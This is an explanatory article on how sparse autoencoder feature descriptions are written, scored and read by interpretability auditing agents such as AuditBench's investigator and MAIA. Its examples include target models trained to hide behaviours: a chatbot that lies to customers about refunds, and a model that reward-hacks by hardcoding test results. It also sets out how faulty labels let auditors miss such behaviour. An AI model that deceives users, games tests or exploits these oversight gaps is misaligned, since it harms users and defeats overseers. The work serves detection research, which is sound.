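# Interpretability and auditing agents that treat feature descriptions as evidence

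## What a feature description is and how an agent comes to read one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. It works from activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) of its text. Since 2023 researchers have had workable methods for splitting these lists into smaller units called features, and they have used other language models to write a short English description of each one. They have also built AI agents that read these descriptions to investigate a model, for instance to find out whether it has a hidden objective or misleads its users in some narrow situation. These agents often see the description but not the numbers behind it, so a wrong description can send a competent investigation in the wrong direction.

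### Features and sparse autoencoders

For one token at one layer, a model's activations form a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each number in the vector is the activation of one neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most are active in contexts that can have little to do with one another, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) notes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the hypotheses that a model represents concepts as directions in the space, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. A feature is one such direction, treated as a single unit of meaning. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in March 2024, the paper reports a feature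 that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text.

Nobody knows the directions in advance. To find candidates, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network, on the activations of the model they want to study, the target model. The first layer turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. The second layer rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each active feature:

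$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The weights $e_i$ and the offsets $c_i$ and $b$ are numbers that the network learns, and $F$ is the size of the dictionary, that is, the number of features. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity spread over many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term rewards a feature for making sense to a person. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, but have to check afterwards whether they are.

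Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Descriptions of the features therefore could not cover the remaining variance, up to 35%.

A dictionary usually contains between 100,000 and 10 million features per model, too many to inspect by hand, according to McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). At one minute a feature, inspecting them would take about ten months of full-time work at the low end and more than eighty years at the high end. Even a single 1,000-token transcript yields 300,000 activations if 300 features are active per token, and many of those features track only syntax or wording, according to a post on the Transformer Circuits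 Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Any tool that passes features to a reader therefore has to leave most of them out.

### How a feature gets its description

In 2023, OpenAI researchers began using language models to label single neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the method. GPT-4 read the 20 inputs, out of 50,000, that most activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. Another model then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the true values. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied much the same protocol to SAE features, but gave GPT-4 only five strongly activating fragments.

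Paulo and colleagues turned this into a cheaper pipeline, an open-source library called Delphi that many later projects use. They first collected activating examples by running their target models over 10 million tokens of general text and recording where each feature was active. The choice of text affects which features can be described. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired on the sample, which left no examples to base a description on. With longer passages, the share fell to 5%.

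Llama 3.1 70B then writes the descriptions. For each feature, it reads 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed below, and briefly states the pattern they share. This costs about 200 dollars per million features. The description depends on which 40 examples the model gets. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a description about buffers as things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of strengths produced a wider description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's activity better (93% accuracy against 74%).

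The last step, scoring, measures that accuracy. In the method Paulo and colleagues call detection, a scorer model receives the description and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out those on which the feature is active. In a variant, fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones on which the feature is active. The researchers tested each feature on 100 activating passages, spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones. The median detection score was 0.74, against 0.51 for a random description, so with a typical description the scorer misjudges about one passage in four.

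The scoring text should be new to the model that wrote the description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, which uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions and has two language models test each other's descriptions. It also includes harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

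### What the score measures and what it leaves out

A detection score measures how well a description works as a rule for sorting text. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. When the non-activating passages are random, few of them contain "stop", so the broad description's score drops very little. The harder negatives are included to catch descriptions that are too broad.

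Even a description that passes may fit more than one feature. McCann went through 722 features that human experts had annotated in two small models and found the phrase "plural nouns" on 101 of them, across 18 layers. The phrase can be true of all 101, and detection scoring can't reveal the overlap because it checks each feature alone.

The larger omission is that detection and fuzzing test only one of the two claims that Templeton and colleagues distinguish about a feature. These scores test whether the concept is present in the text whenever the feature is active, but not whether changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but for which they found no simple pattern in the input. Its detection score was 0.6. They call such units output features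 and propose a separate test for them, intervention scoring. It compares text the model generates with and without a change to the feature, and measures how much the changed text raises the probability that a scorer assigns to the description. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones, which suggests that the usual score marks down some describable features because it tests only their inputs.

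A feature's description may not be enough to explain a particular answer, because two features that fit the same description can affect the answer differently. Another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread examines two features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that are both active on the word "green" in the same prompt. The examples that activate them most strongly are similar, and so are the words they promote, so "the colour green" would be a fair description of both. The model answers "Green". Suppressing one feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged.

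### The agent's loop and the auditing game

An investigator agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that take a written request and return their results as text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal one. Claude Haiku 4.5 is told to find an unusual behaviour in a target model. It can chat with that model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It forms a guess, calls a tool, reads the result, revises the guess and repeats this until it has written 25,000 tokens. It must then name ten candidate behaviours, and another model checks whether any of them matches the actual one.

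Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives an example of the loop working well. The agent guesses from interpretability output that the target recommends bottled water too often, then asks the target questions and finds that it does. In such a transcript, the feature description and the target's replies both appear as plain text. But the replies are direct observations of behaviour, while the description is another model's summary of a few dozen passages, often given without its score.

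An auditing game tests investigators on a problem whose answer is already known. One team trains a behaviour or an objective into a model, and others, who do not know what it is, try to find it. Human auditors can play a given game only once, since afterwards they know the secret, and skilled ones are scarce. Agents can restart from the same state as often as needed, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing average success with and without it. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 agent runs for every combination of target and tool. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own. A game in which every target hides something also cannot measure false alarms, so *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models among the saboteurs.

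### Writers and readers of descriptions

Some agents write feature descriptions and others read them. A writing agent starts from a feature and produces a description. MAIA, an early example, did this for units in vision models. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, which proposes several explanations for an SAE feature, designs experiments to tell them apart and refines the ones that hold up. A writing agent's description is its result, and can be checked against the feature's activations. A reading agent starts from a target model and uses descriptions as evidence about how that model behaves, so a bad description can lead it to a wrong conclusion about the model.

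How much a wrong description can mislead an agent depends on what else the agent can see. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* returns only descriptions. It takes no parameters. It runs the target on 50 fixed prompts, keeps the 50 strongest features at each token, filters out those that a language model judges to be syntactic or incoherent, and returns the published descriptions of the rest. The descriptions come from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and belong to an SAE for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, while the targets are versions of that model with further training. The agent can test a guess about the target's behaviour by questioning the target, but it cannot see the evidence behind a description.

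A reader that also sees activating examples can compare them with the description and notice, for instance, that all ten examples for "legal language" come from tenancy agreements. How much this helps depends on which examples it gets. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *Automating interpretability with agents* that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. An early critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, similarly objected that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A reader that sees the same top examples as the model that wrote the description will probably make the same mistake.

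An agent reading a feature description is best placed to check it when it can run its own experiments on the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent that writes descriptions the tools to do this, and a reading agent could use them too. Their agent writes sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, or pairs that differ in one element. It found that a feature apparently about "video" responded to recorded evidence but not to sentences about music videos. It can also steer, which means adding to or damping the feature while the target model generates text, to see how the output changes. Of these checks, only steering gives direct evidence of what the feature does. The process cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times what Paulo and colleagues paid to write a description, so a reading agent could afford it for a few suspicious features but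 not for a whole dictionary.

### Where an error can enter

An invented example shows where errors can occur. Suppose a team has trained a shop's chatbot to tell customers that their refund period has ended when it hasn't. The chatbot also has a feature, number 4117, that is active on text about rights or offers that have run out, such as a lapsed warranty, an expired visa or an out-of-date coupon.

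The label can be wrong. For example, if the feature's strongest examples happen to come from coupon websites, the explainer model might label it "discount codes and promotions". An investigator agent that reads this label might ask the chatbot about discounts, get honest answers and drop the matter, having reasoned soundly from a false label. It might instead ask about returning a discounted item, find the lie by chance and win the game, in which case the false label would have contributed to a correct finding.

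A tool can choose the wrong features to show an agent. For example, a feature may be accurately labeled "entitlements that have expired", but the agent will never read that label if the tool reports only on a fixed set of prompts and none of them mentions a purchase. It will also miss the label if the feature is active but ranks sixtieth at its token and the tool keeps only the top fifty.

Or the agent draws the wrong inference. It reads "entitlements that have expired", takes this to mean out-of-date information, and spends its remaining turns asking the chatbot when its training data ends. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar in a real run. When agents audited a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions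 about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

In an auditing game, all three failures count as a behaviour that the agent did not name. A researcher has to check the transcript and the feature itself to tell them apart. The agent is more likely to notice some of these failures than others. Activating examples from across the range of strengths would show it visas and warranties under a label about discount codes, and a test sentence about an expired passport would settle whether the label was accurate. Neither check would help if the agent never saw feature 4117.

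## How often feature descriptions are wrong, and in which ways

The invented label "discount codes and promotions" for feature 4117 was wrong because it described only the feature's strongest examples. Real labels mislead in other ways too. Some are false. Others are accurate but fit dozens of features, don't indicate that the feature fails to activate on much of the text they describe, or leave out the feature's effect on the model's answers. Researchers have measured each of these problems separately, on different models and with different tests, so the rates below can't be combined into one overall error rate.

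### False labels

The most direct way to find false labels is to compare them with the features' activating examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, did this for 200 randomly chosen features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with machine-written descriptions. The features came from a dictionary of about 262,000 that Google DeepMind trained on layer 31 of its Gemma 3 27B model. For 155 of the 200, the strongest examples shared no clear pattern, so no short label could have described them well. Of the other 45, 22 had an inaccurate label and 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate one.

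This small check covered one layer in one dictionary. With only 45 coherent features in the sample, the true share of accurate labels among coherent features could be anywhere from about 37% to 65%. The researchers also noticed that good labels were more common among features with low index numbers, which this type of dictionary learns to use first when it rebuilds an activation. An agent that mostly encounters those features would see fewer bad labels than the 11.5% suggests.

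*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of plausible but false labels. Each label was tested by writing new text to fit it and checking whether the feature became active. One feature's Neuronpedia label described web development instructions, but text written to fit it produced no activation. Another feature's label, "third-person singular verbs", also failed the test. That feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles, which is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit the examples but was wrong as a general rule. Both cases were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own labelling method, so they do not indicate how common the problem is.

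### Labels that fit many features

A label can be true of a feature and still not identify it. The 722 expert-annotated features that McCann studied carry only 235 different labels between them. Of these features, 82.1% share their label with at least one other, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it in bits. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that carry label $a$, then a reader who sees a label learns on average

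$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

bits about which feature it belongs to. Picking out one feature from 722 takes 9.50 bits. These labels supply 6.65, and the missing 2.85 bits leave the reader choosing, in effect, among about seven features.

The annotators often saw that a short label left something out. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". According to the notes, some features labelled "plural nouns" were active in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were". Such differences matter in an audit. Suppose three features share the label "deception", but one is active on crime fiction, one on news about fraud and one when the model is about to mislead a user. An agent that reads the label on the crime-fiction feature may report a hidden motive when the target was only summarising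 a detective story.

The 82.1% figure may not apply to the labels that agents read, because experts wrote the labels behind it by hand. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but has not measured them. The collection is also narrow. Thirteen of its fifteen most common labels concern singular or plural nouns and verbs, and the other two are "he" and "she". A random sample of 722 features from a whole dictionary would probably share fewer labels.

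### Features that miss text their label fits

A label based on a feature's activating examples doesn't show where the feature fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these failures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens of text, showed them to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of new snippets that activate the feature. They did not show GPT-4.1-mini a label. In early trials, adding one made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

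The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of 0.9 or higher, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures do not seem to be explained by snippets that imitated the real examples poorly. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

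Detection scoring largely misses this problem, because few of the random passages on which a feature is inactive will fit its label. A feature labelled "harmful requests" could therefore score highly while missing many harmful requests. An agent that doesn't find this label in its tool's output can't conclude that the target saw no harmful request.

One known cause is feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, so a general feature such as "math" may learn to stay inactive wherever a specific one such as "algebra" is active. This may partly explain why larger dictionaries have lower average sensitivity, which was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of a million.

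A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label when the language or script changes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Text can be converted mechanically between the two without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. Such features presumably track the sentence's meaning. Karne kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning, and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

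| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as reworded English ones, and they missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of writing most common in the model's training data. The miss rates fit this, since English makes up 40% to 45% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%, but the study did not test the cause.

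The gap in miss rates between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks. Karne chose the features because they were active on English and Russian versions of these sentences, which lowers the miss rates for those two languages. This does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. Karne also read activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as missing may have been active earlier, and a related feature may have been active in its place.

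Karne also checked some of the missed features by hand and found that their labels were largely accurate for the examples that activated them most strongly. On the same website and for the same model, Meng and colleagues found about half the labels wrong, even among coherent features. But the two samples were very different. Karne's dictionaries had 16,384 features each, one-sixteenth as many as the one Meng and colleagues sampled, and every feature was already known to be active on the same content in two languages. Error rates measured on hand-picked features are a poor guide to error rates for the features a tool might return from a large dictionary, and vice versa.

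### Effects that a label leaves out

Most published labels describe the text that activates a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead study the feature's effect on the model, which they calculate from the model's weights without running any text. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. They count a feature as having a clear token meaning if its ten most favoured tokens are spelled similarly, the model represents those tokens similarly, and the effect is concentrated on few tokens.

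On average, about 24% of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B passed this test, and about 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost nothing in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These percentages depend on cut-offs that the researchers set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the percentages themselves.

They then checked the predictions by setting features to zero while the model ran. Removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its favoured token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed, in 88% to 100% of pairs depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that had passed and between 0.02 and 0.13 for those that had failed.

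Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Liu and Deng found features in every layer that concentrate the next layer's attention on a few places or attract attention themselves. In the median pair, removing a feature that concentrates attention changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. A label written from activating examples can describe the text around such a feature but not its effect on attention. Some of the 155 features in which Meng and colleagues saw no pattern may be of this type, although nobody has checked.

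For an auditor, a feature's effect on the output can matter more than the topic it responds to. One feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B makes both "trusted" and "distrust" more likely. An agent that sees this feature labelled "trust" might suppose that the target model is inclined to trust a user, although the feature also promotes the opposite word. Liu and Deng did not score any labels, so their results show how much an input description can leave out, but not how often published descriptions have misled readers.

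### Labels read on a fine-tuned model

All of these studies apply each label to the model whose activations produced it. An auditor often can't do this, and the agents that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had to rely on the original model's labels. Reusing labels avoids the need to train and label a new dictionary for every target model, but it assumes that the old labels are still accurate.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, changes the activations that the SAE takes as input but not the SAE itself, which is a separate network. A feature may keep its meaning but become more or less active. It may start responding to something new, which makes its old label false. The target may also learn a concept that the SAE has no feature for, so no label will mention it. In the refund example, feature 4117 might still respond to expired coupons and visas, while the chatbot's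 new habit of lying about refunds depends on a direction that the SAE never learned.

No published study seems to measure how often labels remain accurate after fine-tuning. The closest studies measure how much the features themselves change. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning problems and found that only a small subset of the features at layer 25 shifted much. They then set the most-shifted features to zero, measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, and concluded that the shifted features were tied to specific capabilities.

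*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) takes a similar approach. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and used the original model's SAE to find the features that each task disrupted. They argue that because the SAE does not change, any change in its output reflects a real change in the model. This is a good reason to use the old SAE to measure changes, but a feature's old description may no longer fit once the feature has changed.

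A study of an image model suggests that feature labels are more likely to stay correct after fine-tuning if the training preserves the model's representations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tested a method that uses an SAE to constrain how fine-tuning can change the model. The original model had classified one image of a pirate ship as a schooner. After constrained training, the schooner and pirate-ship features were both still active on that image, but the pirate-ship feature was now stronger. Both labels remained correct, and only the ranking changed. According to the same paper, standard fine-tuning changes the representations themselves, which is presumably closer to how the target models in auditing games were trained.

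If fine-tuning a language model changes only a small subset of its features, most of the old labels probably stay accurate. But the features that change are likely to be those involved in what the fine-tuning taught, including any planted behaviour, so the labels an auditor most needs would be the most at risk. Researchers could measure how much accuracy the labels lose by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and scoring the old labels on both.

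### Why a good average can hide the errors that matter

An average score counts every feature in the dictionary equally, but an agent reads only the few dozen or few hundred labels that a tool has selected. Suppose that 20 features in a dictionary of 100,000 relate to a target model's hidden behaviour. If all 20 labels were wrong instead of right, the overall share of wrong labels would rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

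Rare features are also the least likely to be included in the average. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and that stayed active on shortened snippets. Those conditions excluded 79% of the features in their million-feature dictionaries. A hidden behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances may depend on features that rarely activate on ordinary text, and nobody knows how sensitive those features are.

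The same problem affects another common measure of SAE quality, the share of activation variance the SAE explains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, almost all of the variance lies along one direction, because a few activations are extremely large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for this model that explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. The 33% figure is more relevant to most of what the model represents.

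The features that matter most to a model can be among the least reproducible. To rank features by importance, the researchers set each one to zero and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. The top-ranked features were mostly pieces of the one dominant direction, which each SAE had split differently.

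Descriptions of a model's most important features can be close to useless. Researchers scored descriptions of the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.55 when one model wrote the descriptions and another scored them, and 0.67 when the two models swapped roles. Training the SAE without the dominant direction raised these scores to 0.73 and 0.74, but the same change lowered scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Still, an agent whose tool picks out the most important features could receive much worse labels than the dictionary's average suggests.

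### How label errors change an agent's conclusion

An illustrative calculation shows what these errors could cost an investigation. The numbers are invented. Suppose a target has exactly one of 14 hidden behaviours, all equally likely, so that an agent starts with a belief of 1/14, or 7%, in each. The agent's tool sometimes returns a cluster of labels that matches one of them, such as several labels about refunds and expired rights. Say that such a cluster appears with probability 0.5 if the matching behaviour is present and 0.1 if it isn't. When the agent sees the refund cluster, its belief that the target lies about refunds should become

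$$\frac{0.5 \times \frac{1}{14}}{0.5 \times \frac{1}{14} + 0.1 \times \frac{13}{14}} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 1.3} \approx 28\%$$

Now let label errors weaken the signal. Features that miss relevant text, or that have false labels, make the cluster appear less often when the behaviour is present, say with probability 0.3. Broad or shared labels make it appear more often when the behaviour is absent, say with probability 0.2. The same sum gives

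$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 2.6} \approx 10\%$$

so the agent has learned almost nothing. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the behaviour is present than if it is absent. It has fallen from 5 to 1.5.

A behavioural probe is a question or task the agent gives the target to see whether it shows the behaviour. Suppose the agent asks the chatbot about a refund that is still valid, the chatbot denies it, and this answer is 20 times more likely if the target has the behaviour than if it doesn't. The agent's belief that the target has the behaviour then rises from 28% to 88% with the accurate labels, from 10% to 70% with the faulty ones, and from 7% to 61% with no labels. The probe therefore supplies most of the evidence in every case. The labels are useful mainly for deciding which of the 14 behaviours to probe first. A cluster points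 to the right behaviour about one time in four when the labels are good, and about one time in ten when they are faulty.

An agent can also go wrong by treating related labels as independent evidence. A second cluster about refunds, with the same likelihood ratio of 5, would raise belief from 28% to 66% if it were independent of the first. But the same labelling model, with the same instructions and the same tendency to summarise only the strongest examples, may have seen coupon websites for several similar features and made the same mistake each time. Once the first cluster has appeared, the second is then likely whether or not the behaviour is present. If its probability is 0.9 with the behaviour and 0.8 without it, the second cluster has a ratio of only 1.125 and raises belief from 28% to 30%.

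Using a second labelling model may not help much, because it would usually read the same examples of the same features, though there is little direct evidence on this. Karne used labels from two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, and found that features missed Cyrillic 1.35 and 1.36 times as often as Latin at layer 53. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the miss rate depends on the features' activity and the labels only decided which features entered the test. The labels themselves are more informative. For the feature that missed the Cyrillic sentence about the skier, one model wrote "Olympic athletes" and the other "Olympic athletes and comebacks". For a feature that missed a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases in Latin script, both wrote "diseases and conditions". Karne chose these examples to illustrate the misses, so they can't show how often two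 labelling models agree, but in neither case would comparing the two labels have alerted an agent to the problem.

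## Agents that test descriptions by experiment: MAIA and its successors

An agent that chooses its own inputs can test a feature on new ones and measure the response, which a second labelling model reading the same examples can't do. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents such an agent, MAIA, for models that process images. An earlier agent from members of the same group also ran experiments, but only with text.

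### What MAIA reads and what it measures

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Its instructions contain a task, such as describing what activates unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier, and a library of Python functions. MAIA writes a short program that calls some of these functions, then writes the next program after receiving the results. It repeats this until it is confident enough to give a description and a short label.

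| Function | What it does | What MAIA gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `neuron` | Runs images through the target model | The unit's activation on each image, and a copy with the most active region highlighted |
| `dataset_exemplars` | Searches ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | The 15 images that activate the unit most, with their activations |
| `text2image` | Has Stable Diffusion draw images from prompts that MAIA writes | New images |
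| `edit_images` | Has InstructPix2Pix change one thing in an image | The original and the edited version |
| `describe_images` | Has a second copy of GPT-4V describe the highlighted regions | One caption per image |
| `summarize_images` | Has a second copy of GPT-4V find what a set of images shares | One summary |
| `log_experiment` | Saves results for later steps | Its own earlier images, activations and notes |

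The activations and highlighted regions are measurements of the target. Another model writes the captions and summaries, without access to the earlier experiments or MAIA's current hypothesis. MAIA can also view the images directly, so it doesn't depend on the captions.

Image titles are a less obvious source of text. In the worked examples that MAIA receives, each generated image is titled with the prompt used to create it. If Stable Diffusion ignores half of the prompt, the log pairs a real activation with an inaccurate description of the image.

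*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, from MIT CSAIL, describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first fetched the images that most activated the neuron, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. These images left open whether the neuron was responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties, so a model labelling them in one pass would have had to guess. MAIA instead generated and edited images to test each possibility separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. Since the face was in both versions, the bow tie is the likelier cause. The paper also mentions a test with a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which helps to separate the effect of the garment from that of its usual wearer.

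### Scores on artificial and real neurons

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial ones. Each uses an object detector to look for whatever a given phrase names, and the detector's confidence serves as the neuron's activation. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to a concept only when a second one is present, such as a dog with a leash.

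Crowd workers saw the true phrase and two descriptions, and chose the description that fitted better. They preferred MAIA's description in 73% of trials against MILAN, a model that captions a neuron's top images in one pass, and in 53% of trials against human experts. The experts were eight interpretability researchers who described a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's functions. Workers preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials.

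These percentages show which of two descriptions was more accurate, but not how many were correct. The detector also limits the test to simple concepts. It can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

For real neurons, the researchers took 100 units from each of three vision models and tested how well the labels predicted activations. GPT-4 read each label and wrote seven image prompts that fitted it and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each label with prompts from the combined pool, and the image generator DALL-E 3 produced the images. Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one method's label mentions only trains, a dog image prompted by a rival label may end up among that method's unrelated images and activate the neuron strongly.

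In a separate test, ten people per neuron read a description and chose which of four sets of images activated the neuron. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on matching images, ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| Activation on matching images, DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Activation on matching images, CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
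| Readers who chose correctly, ResNet-152 | 66.0% | – | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Readers who chose correctly, DINO | 48.0% | – | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| Readers who chose correctly, CLIP | 57.2% | – | 65.2% | 69.6% |

MAIA beat MILAN in every row, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect, another method that runs no new experiments, is less clear. Images that match a good label should produce high activations, and unrelated images should produce low ones. The difference between the two was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA on ResNet-152 (2.23 against 2.17) and on CLIP (1.81 against 1.66). MAIA had a clear lead only on DINO.

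The reader test most closely resembles the situation of an auditor who has only the description. MAIA's descriptions helped, but readers who used them still chose the wrong images between a fifth and a third of the time.

### Acting on the result

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to decide which neurons a classifier should keep. They trained a small network to recognise four breeds of dog on images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. The test images changed these pairings, so a network that had learned the backgrounds would make mistakes. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons from the final layer and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a single breed in any setting. The researchers then trained a new final classifier on those neurons alone, using the original, unbalanced images.

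| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| All, original model | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen from MILAN's captions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's captions | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because GPT-4V examined the neurons in both. When it captioned each neuron's top images in one pass and the researchers kept the neurons with captions about dogs, accuracy was lower than with the original model. When it could run experiments, accuracy rose by more than ten points. A neuron for corgis and a neuron for the beach where corgis usually appear can have the same top images, so telling them apart requires a test image such as a corgi in the snow.

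The comparison isn't perfectly even. MAIA's prompt included a direct question about whether a neuron was spurious, a list of the backgrounds in the training images and an instruction to lean towards "spurious" when unsure. The captioning methods had no such guidance. The paper also gives no estimate of how much the result would vary if MAIA chose again.

MAIA's search for bias in an ImageNet classifier is only a demonstration. Rott Shaham and colleagues treated the classifier's score for one class as the unit, and asked MAIA to find members of the class that scored low. For Labrador retrievers, it found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black dogs. For flagpoles, it found uniform behaviour. Nobody scored these findings against a known list of the classifier's biases, and the researchers describe them as broad categories of failure.

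### How an experiment can mislead

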